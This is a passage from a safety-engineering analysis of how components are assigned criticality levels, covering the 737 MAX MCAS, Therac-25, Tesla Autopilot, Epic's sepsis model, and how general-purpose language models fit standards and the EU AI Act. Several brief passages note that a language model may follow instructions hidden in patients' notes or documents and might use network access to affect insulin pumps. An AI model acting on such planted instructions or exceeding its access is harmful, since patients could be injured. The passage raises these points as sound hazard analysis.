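Engineers may underrate the severity of a failure, for instance by assuming that a false runway outline would only annoy the pilots. They may overrate a human safeguard, for instance by expecting radiologists to read scans just as carefully when a triage tool hasn't flagged them. The component's function may change while its level stays the same. Or the analysis may leave the component out, so that nobody considers what its failure could do.

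These errors often occur together. In aviation, for example, an engineer who expects too much of pilots will also underrate the severity.

Manufacturers seldom publish their ratings. Of the four cases here, only the Boeing 737 MAX has a public formal rating. For the others, one has to infer the level from how the manufacturer designed, described or analysed the product.

### The 737 MAX and its "major" rating

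Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. MCAS used hand-written rules and a table of values, not AI, and it worked as specified.

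Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, and tests showed that they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the movable tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was high. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later.

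Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, adds a commercial reason in its *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash. MCAS made the new aircraft handle so much like the previous model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

In late 2012, Boeing had pilots experience an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, the most that MCAS could then command at one time. Boeing rated the hazard in normal flight as major, the middle of aviation's five classes. That rating is on record, but the software's level has to be inferred. A major failure condition calls for level C, but MCAS ran in the flight control computer alongside other functions, and a more critical function could have raised the level of the shared software.

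The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, promptly trim away the extra force on the control column, and follow memorised procedures. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, traces these assumptions to FAA guidance. Boeing used them for all its models, and KNKT calls them industry standards.

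In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concludes that Boeing did not adequately consider how these simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

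The Lion Air captain reacted to the first MCAS activation by pulling back on the column in less than two seconds, as fast as Boeing had assumed. On earlier 737s, this would have stopped the stabiliser, but here it kept moving for ten seconds until the captain used the trim switches. Boeing had made MCAS override that protection because a pilot's pull would otherwise have stopped MCAS when it was needed. The aviation blog Satcom Guru argues that removing the protection should by itself have raised the rating to hazardous.

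More than 20 further activations followed in about six minutes. The captain countered them, then handed over to the first officer, whose shorter inputs did not fully undo each movement. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They solved the problem by switching off the electric trim, after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations.

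After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use that procedure, but this did not make them a reliable enough safeguard. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that the crew later turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

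### More authority under the same rating

In March 2016, about a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing raised the limit on how far each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because flight tests had shown that more movement was necessary. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could now push it to the stop.

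Boeing reviewed the rating and left it at major. KNKT gives two accounts of the review. In one, Boeing's pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, and the high-speed case, which had hardly changed, determined the overall rating. In the other, nobody simulated the full 2.5 degrees. In both accounts, Boeing assessed only a single activation. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse, because they assumed the flight crew would fully restore the trim each time.

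The written safety assessment did not keep up with the design. The FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the approval. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019) that the assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft went into service with Revision E. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing considered an update unnecessary because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

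Boeing also analysed sensor failures by their worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. This was potentially catastrophic but extremely improbable, so the design passed. Boeing did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS because the worst case was already catastrophic. It did not separately analyse a single false reading, which was far more likely and which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

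AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), a news report on a US Inspector General's investigation, reports that FAA flight test staff knew about the larger limit but key certification engineers said they did not. JATR found that the FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The responsible FAA office had 45 people, while Boeing's organisation for delegated approvals had about 1,500. Boeing's insiders knew the system well but shared the mistaken assumption. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

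### What a higher rating would have required

The rating affected how thoroughly Boeing had to look for causes and how much backup the design needed.

| Rating of an unintended activation | Allowed probability per flight hour | Detailed failure analyses | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (Boeing's rating in normal flight) | 10⁻⁵ | Not required | One was acceptable |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Required | Generally two |
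| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Required | No single failure may be enough to cause it |

The detailed analyses are a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part's failure, and a fault tree, which works back from the dangerous event to its causes. Both would have identified the single sensor as a problem.

The probability limit alone might not have forced a change. KNKT estimates that the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Each aircraft has two sensors, so that is one known failure in a million sensor hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate is ten times the limit for a hazardous condition but well within the limit for a major one. But one failure is weak evidence for a rate. Across all 737s, Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in ten million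 hours, almost exactly the limit for a hazardous condition. KNKT still concludes that a hazardous condition should not have depended on one sensor, and a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor at any failure rate.

Boeing had in fact rated an unintended activation as hazardous in the more extreme manoeuvres outside normal flight. It estimated that an aircraft is in such conditions one-thousandth of the time and relaxed the limit accordingly:

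10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour

The limit for the hazardous case was therefore ten times looser than for the major one. The international panel, quoted by Satcom Guru, observed that this is not a standard way to show compliance. The calculation also treats the failure and the extreme conditions as independent, but repeated MCAS activations can force an aircraft out of normal flight.

A higher rating would have helped by making Boeing question the specification and the choice of sensor. More rigorous coding would not have helped, since the software met its specification.

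The FAA (2020) let the aircraft fly again after a review of more than 22 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure. While checking this, the FAA and Boeing found a second computer fault, classed as extremely remote, in which safety did depend on a quick response, and Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

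The second fault suggests that other ratings may rest on the same assumption. JATR recommended that the FAA check whether each major hazard for which pilot action is a key protection could be catastrophic. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reported that there was still no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. It proposed that manufacturers develop a method and test pilots with all the effects of a failure present at once.

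Investigators disagree about how far Boeing departed from the rules. JATR found that Boeing went against its own instructions by relying mainly on pilots before trying to design the hazard out. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the approval had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that compliance makes matters worse, because a compliant aircraft that crashes twice in five months is evidence against the regulations. In 2021 the Inspector General reached the narrower conclusion that the FAA's process was inadequate for new systems that manufacturers add to older aircraft, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

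### Therac-25 and the missing software

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or direct a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

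AECL's earlier machines had independent hardware interlocks that blocked the beam if the settings were unsafe. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to the software, some of which came from the older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, a fault tree, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. It counted only computer failures caused by broken hardware or random interference. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

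In two of the accidents, both fatal and both at a clinic in Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to the code for electrons. If the correction came within about eight seconds, the program could miss it, and the patient received the strong beam with no target in the way. The older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its interlocks stopped the beam and the only result was a blown fuse.

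The Therac-25's software had no formal level, as IEC 62304 did not appear until 2006. Under that standard the software would be class C, because it could kill a patient and little outside the software could prevent this. The standard also treats unclassified software as class C by default, which makes the omission harder to repeat.

Leaving the software out also misled AECL after the accidents began. After a 1985 overdose in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch, though it had not reproduced the failure. It modified the machine and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued. In 1987, after pressure from the FDA and its Canadian counterpart, AECL added independent hardware protection.

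### Driver assistance and inattentive drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, using neural networks to interpret camera images. The driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

NHTSA had analysed 467 crashes in detail when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

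Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

Autopilot has no formal level on the public record. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the law does not require an ASIL. How much the level might depend on the driver as a safeguard can only be inferred. Suppose a manufacturer rates failure to detect a stopped vehicle as S3 for severity and E3 for exposure. The failure is ASIL A if at least 99% of drivers would brake in time (C1), but ASIL C if fewer than 90% would (C3).

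A manufacturer could assign the lower level without breaking any rule, because ISO 26262 assumes that drivers obey the law, and ISO 21448, which covers foreseeable misuse, defines no criticality levels. The crash figures show that drivers often weren't paying attention in situations where the design depended on it. They don't establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require comparing crashes per mile on similar roads.

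### A sepsis model used as decision support

Early treatment improves a patient's chance of surviving sepsis. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model trained on past records to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Doctors and nurses decided what to do about a high score, so the model had no authority over treatment.

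Wong, Otles and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They measured the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

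At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, but staff would have had to investigate many false alarms to find them.

This model has no formal software level on public record either. Epic sold it as decision support, without FDA review. FDA guidance issued in September 2022 generally treats software that gives time-critical alerts, such as sepsis warnings, as a medical device. The agency assigns its Enhanced documentation level to sepsis warnings in critical care, which suggests it would grade a similar product the same way.

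This model was less clearly classed too low than the components in the other cases. Wong and colleagues measured its predictions but not injuries, and a patient the model misses still receives ordinary care. The danger is that staff take a low score as reassurance, and the study did not examine how often they did.

A later evaluation of the model by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, casts doubt on the safeguard itself (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). When they counted only the scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering tests or treatment, the model did about as well as guessing. Its scores had partly reflected what clinicians already suspected, so a doctor who treats a high score as a second opinion may not be getting an independent one.

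Epic disputed the 2021 findings, but in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with students monitoring instruments in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable automated aid failed to point out certain events, students using it responded to only 59% of them, although their instruments showed everything they needed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

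Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
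|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience mattered only when a suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then chose the wrong category more than half the time. They were choosing among several categories in an artificial setting, so these are not the rates at which radiologists miss cancers in practice.

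Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11 percentage points, and images showing what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce that drop.

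A bias of this kind could change the class of the head scan triage tool, which was class A on the assumption that radiologists overlook 2% of bleeds. If a missing flag made them overlook 20% instead, the risk of death or permanent damage would be

1 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02

or one in 50 for each patient with a bleed, four times the company's limit. The tool would be class C even though a radiologist still read every scan.

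### What recalls can measure

Accident investigations can't establish how common misclassification is, because investigators examine a component's level only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a manufacturer classes 1,000 components at a low level, 50 of them belong higher, and only two of those 50 cause an accident. Investigators will find those two but won't learn about the other 48, or about the 950 classed correctly.

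Ronquillo and Zuckerman (2017) searched FDA databases for devices that manufacturers recalled from 2011 to 2015 mainly because of software defects. They found 627 devices, comprising 1.4 million units. Twelve of the devices, with 190,596 units, were in the highest-risk category of recall. Eleven of the twelve had reached the market through a review that Ronquillo and Zuckerman describe as not requiring evidence of safety or effectiveness, and the twelfth was exempt from review.

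They conclude that review before sale has not caught all the software problems that could harm patients. The figures support that, but they don't show that the lighter route lets through more dangerous software. Most devices reach the market through that route or are exempt, so we would expect the same of most recalled devices. A fair comparison would need the number of devices on each route that manufacturers never recalled.

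For AI devices, Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), examined 878 products that the FDA had authorised by March 2024. All had gone through the usual class II route. The researchers found 162 recalls and sorted them by the recorded cause:

| Recorded cause | Recalls of AI devices | Share |
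|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% |
| All other causes | 22 | 14% |

Including the seven recalls due to software changes, software accounted for 75 recalls, or 46%, compared with 9% for all devices on this route. The higher share is unsurprising for products that consist largely of software. With only seven recalls due to changes, there is little sign here of functions that came to need a higher rating than they were first given, although some of the 37 open cases may turn out to be of this kind.

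The AI devices averaged about 0.18 recalls each, against more than three for a comparison group of software-related devices. This difference doesn't mean that AI devices are safer, because Chen and colleagues assembled the comparison group partly by searching recall records for the word "software", which favours devices with recalls. Many of the AI devices were also new and had little time to go wrong.

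Neither study compares recalls by IEC 62304 class, and the FDA's list of causes has no entry for a wrong classification. A recall for poor software design could involve a class C program with an ordinary bug or a class A program that should have been class C. To estimate how often manufacturers class software too low, researchers would need independent experts to classify the software again in a random sample of products, including those without recalls.

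### Whether trained raters agree

Such a study would work only if experts tend to agree, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt had people rate everyday public hazards on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection and training. The disagreements came partly from different beliefs about what matters, which more training is unlikely to change.

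In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) of Automated Automotive Systems* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues wrote explicit rules that link the ratings to measurable quantities. They tested the severity and controllability rules in a workshop with international car safety experts. The rules reduced the variation in ratings, but they help only with situations the team foresaw.

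Teams also differ over what to rate. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups of hospital staff analyse the same process for giving antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures appeared on both groups' lists, and the groups scored even those differently. If two competent teams overlap so little, either one may leave out something important, as AECL left out its software.

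Using a second team is therefore an easy way to find omissions, but agreement between teams doesn't prove that a rating is right. Boeing's engineers and test pilots agreed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single activation, because they all expected pilots to restore the trim each time. A second team working from the same guidance would probably have reached the same conclusion.

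Checking the assumption that pilots could cope would have been more useful, but Boeing's records made that difficult. JATR found that Boeing kept such assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from its requirements database. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment. When the MCAS limit rose to 2.5 degrees, there was no clear procedure for going back to the sheets and checking whether the assumption still held.

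## General-purpose models without a fixed function

MCAS, the Therac-25's software and Epic's sepsis model each had a specific function, so engineers could at least have worked out what a failure would do. A large language model has no such function when it is supplied. A hospital could use the same model to draft reports, fill in drug orders or set a patient's insulin rate, and the supplier might not know about any of these uses.

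This suggests a short argument:

1. A criticality level belongs to a function in a particular context.
2. A general-purpose model has no single function.
3. Therefore the model by itself has no level.

If the argument holds, nobody can build a "class C language model", no matter how much the supplier tests it. Both premises are mostly true, but each has exceptions that matter in practice.

### Whether a level needs a function

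The first premise matches how engineers grade most parts. The runway detector went from level D to level A, and the triage tool from class A to class C, because each had a new use, not because its network changed.

Some parts receive a level even though they have no fixed function. An operating system may run the brakes in one machine and a seat heater in another, but its supplier can still claim a systematic capability for it, such as suitability for safety functions up to SIL 3. The word "level" can therefore mean either a required level, which is the assurance a part needs for its function, or an achieved level, which is the assurance it already has because of how its developers built it. A general-purpose model has no required level because it has no fixed function, but it could still have an achieved one, as an operating system does.

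Operating systems are general-purpose, but they can have an achieved level because each of their services has a specification that holds in every product. A program that requests four kilobytes of memory must get four kilobytes that no other program can change, whatever the program is for. The obstacle for language models is that they have no specification that covers all their uses. A language model's service is to give a suitable answer, and what counts as suitable depends on the use. A summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy may be fine for billing but deadly if a doctor relies on it to prescribe.

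### How general a model is inside a product

The second premise is true of a model as the supplier sells it, but a manufacturer can narrow the model's job. Suppose the maker of the insulin pump uses a language model to turn a doctor's dictated order into a form with fields for drug, rate, start time and duration. Ordinary software rejects any output that doesn't fit the form. The model can then fail by producing no valid form or by putting a wrong value in a field, and engineers can list those failures without knowing how the model works.

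A chat window on the same pump is harder to assess. The manufacturer may have meant it for questions about alarms, but a nurse can also ask how to convert a dose from one type of insulin to another. Instructing the model to refuse such questions makes an answer less likely but does not rule it out. The model may also follow sentences that look like instructions in text it reads, such as patients' notes.

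In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask what task a system supports, which decisions or actions it may influence, what the limits of its intended use are, and what it should not be used for. The maker of the form-filler could answer these questions in a paragraph. For the chat window, the answer to the last question would be a long list of forbidden topics, and the manufacturer would have to show that the model avoids them.

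### Rating the model's role in each product

The simplest response to the argument is to leave the model ungraded and grade the job it does in each product. Under IEC 62304, the model is then software of unknown provenance (SOUP), like a bought-in operating system. The same model could have three different ratings on one ward:

| Role | Worst credible result of an error | External safeguard | Likely class |
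|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a monthly report on pump use | A manager has to correct the report | None needed | A |
| Fills in the order form | Fatal overdose | A pharmacist compares each form with the recording | A if the check makes the remaining risk acceptable, otherwise C |
| Sets the insulin rate | Fatal overdose | None | C |

This approach needs no new kind of level, and manufacturers already know how to apply it. Its main drawback is that evidence from one role is of little use in judging the model in another. To be 95% confident that fewer than one form in 1,000 has a wrong rate, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 test orders without an error. Those tests don't show how well the model summarises patients' notes. A company that used the model in 12 roles, each with the same target, would need about 36,000 test cases and someone who knew the right answer to each, though a summary may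 have no single right answer.

Grading each role also misses failures that many products share. Suppose a hospital uses 20 products from different manufacturers, all built on the same model. Each manufacturer analyses the hazards of its own product and may count on staff to use other systems if it fails. If the model misreads a newly introduced unit of measurement, or the model supplier's servers go down, all 20 products could fail on the same day. None of the 20 hazard analyses has to cover this, because each is about one product.

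### Building a model for an assumed context

Car makers can grade a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context.

A chip maker, for example, doesn't know all the future uses of its microcontroller. It assumes one, such as controlling a steering motor, and works out the safety requirements and ASIL for that use. It develops the chip to that level and records its assumptions in a safety manual. The car maker later derives its own requirements and compares them with the manual. The car maker can rely on the chip maker's work if they match, but otherwise one of the two companies has to change its design. If the manual assumes that a separate circuit resets a frozen chip within ten milliseconds, for instance, the car maker has to fit one.

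A model supplier could state some assumptions of this kind more easily than others:

| Assumption | Microcontroller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the part does | Executes a published set of instructions | Answers requests, with no general definition of a correct answer |
| Conditions of use | Temperature, voltage, vibration | Language and length of input, but no natural limit on subject |
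| Failure rate | Estimated from wear tests and field data | Measurable only for a named task and mix of inputs |
| Protection the buyer must add | A circuit that resets a frozen chip | A check on every output that could cause harm |

The supplier can guarantee the version and the format. It can also block any output that doesn't fit a template, so that the rate field always contains a number, but the number may still be wrong. To state an error rate, the supplier would have to pick a task, such as transcribing spoken drug orders in English on adult wards, and test the model on it. The model would then be an element out of context for that task only, and every further task would need its own assumptions and tests.

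A general-purpose model's development history also makes an ASIL hard to assign, because the level depends partly on how developers built the part. Developers trained the model on a large share of the public internet without first writing data requirements for drug orders. The supplier would have to rely mainly on tests of the finished model, which cannot show that its error rate is very low.

Suppliers also have little commercial reason to take this on, because it's easier to exclude safety-related uses in the terms of sale than to take responsibility for a model's use in a pump. The EU's AI Act now counters this somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect in July 2026, including one that requires a company supplying a model for use in a "high-risk" AI system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The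 agreement must set out what information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open source.

Such an agreement could contain the same kinds of assumptions as a chip's safety manual. But the Act doesn't require the agreement to state a criticality level or an error rate. A supplier that dislikes the terms can also refuse to sell the model for high-risk uses.

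### Models that write or check safety software

A language model can also affect a product without being part of it, as when developers use one to write code, generate tests or look for hazards. The model may introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one that someone else made. Safety standards treat a model used this way as a tool.

DO-178C, the aviation software guideline, requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required task and nobody verifies its output. The amount of work depends on what the tool's error could do and on the level of the software. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

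| What the tool does | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and developers use the result to justify skipping other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and could at worst miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars. A tool needs no qualification if its errors can't affect safety or if the developers are very likely to detect them.

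A language model that writes level A code would need to be qualified at TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. TQL-1 requires a tool to be built about as rigorously as level A software, and a language model cannot meet that requirement. The developers therefore have to verify everything it writes. This limits how much work the model saves, because 43 of the 71 objectives at level A concern verification and apply whoever writes the code. Developers likewise seldom qualify a compiler and instead test the program it produces.

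EASA's proposal for AI tools also waives qualification if someone verifies the output fully and independently. Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a model writes 20,000 lines of code containing 20 dangerous faults, one per thousand lines. If independent tests find 90% of them, two remain. But suppose the same model also writes the tests, and half of the faults come from misunderstandings repeated in the tests. The tests then miss all ten of those faults and one of the other ten, so 11 remain, even though the tests may look just as thorough.

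Full verification is especially hard when the output is a list. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model and a collection of aviation incident reports to suggest hazards. An expert reviews every suggestion before it can enter a certification document. The paper places the tool at EASA's level 1A, the lowest level at which a person deals with the AI directly.

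The expert can reject a bad suggestion but can't review a hazard that the model never suggested. If analysts make their own list first and then use HaGen to extend it, HaGen's omissions do no harm. If they start from HaGen's list and only cross out the bad entries, they rely on the list being complete, which nobody has verified. In that case, the tool should need qualification under EASA's proposal. The same question arises for Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements. Ryan reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition in September 2026. Engineers can look up each requirement Xcert AI cites, but to find one it missed they have to search the regulations themselves.

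### Rating the model by what it can do

All of these methods start from how the AI is used. Regulators and AI companies also rate models by their capabilities, regardless of use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its research service updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

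6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's learned numbers and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the stricter duties apply. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

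The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report compares these duties with good practice in other safety-critical industries. An aircraft manufacturer would recognize them, but they apply to the company as a whole, and a pump maker can't learn from them how often the model misreads a drug order.

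The amount of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so some AI companies test for dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) has two thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could create new ways. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

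A capability rating and a criticality level measure different things. Capability testers want to know the most a model can do. A model that breaks into a network in three attempts out of ten is a serious threat, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Safety engineers want to know how often a model fails at an ordinary task. A model that gets 997 out of 1,000 dictated rates right would still enter a wrong rate about twice a week on a ward with 100 orders a day.

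A small model well below every capability threshold could make the same mistakes, so a low capability rating does not justify a low criticality level. Some uses of a highly rated model also don't need a high criticality level. For example, a model rated Critical for capability may be harmless if it only drafts a monthly report from a spreadsheet.

A model's capability can still affect the level, because engineers usually design the barriers between harmless and dangerous parts to prevent accidents, not deliberate attacks. Suppose the report-drafting assistant has an account that lets it run commands on the hospital network, and the pumps are on the same network. If the model can break into well-defended systems, an ordinary password is poor evidence that it can't affect a pump. An attacker might be able to make it do so by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The manufacturer should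 then remove the network access or stop treating the role as harmless. A capability rating is therefore useful in the hazard analysis, though it can't replace the level.

### The AI Act's high-risk test

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists four levels of risk for complete AI systems, as opposed to models: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The law bans systems in the first group. High-risk systems are subject to requirements that resemble those in safety standards, such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act has no grades within the high-risk group, so a high-risk label works more like a device's regulatory class than like a DAL or a SIL.

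A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if certain EU laws cover the product and an outside body must assess it. The use route covers a list of sensitive uses, including sorting emergency calls and serving as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. The explanatory text adds that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that assistance, convenience and better performance are not safety functions.

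On its own, the purpose test would let a company avoid the high-risk group by describing its system carefully, as the pump maker could by calling the form-filler a convenience. But under another new clause, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The form-filler should therefore qualify, since a wrong rate can kill a patient. It is less clear whether a pharmacist's check changes this, because the clause doesn't mention external safeguards. The form-filler might be both class A under IEC 62304 and high-risk under the AI Act.

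The Act applies directly to AI in medical devices. In aircraft and cars, only a few of its articles apply, and the EU has to write the corresponding requirements into the rules for each industry. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments moved machinery into this second group. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, even if one company makes both the model and the product.

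### Preparatory tasks and changes of purpose

A system on the list of sensitive uses can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions for a person to review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people or to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to.

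An ambulance control room might use a language model to translate emergency calls for a dispatcher, who reads the translation and decides how urgent each call is. Translation looks like preparatory work, so the provider might claim the exemption. If the model also suggested a priority, it would be sorting the calls and would almost certainly be high-risk.

But the translation can influence the decision just as much. If the model turns "chest pain" into "back pain" in one call out of 500, and the control room translates 50,000 calls a year, dispatchers will read the wrong symptom 100 times a year. The sentence will be fluent, so a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language has no way to notice the error. The provider should therefore not claim the exemption just because a person makes the decision.

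The provider makes this judgement itself, much as a manufacturer proposes a criticality level. It must record its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form for exempt systems but kept these main checks.

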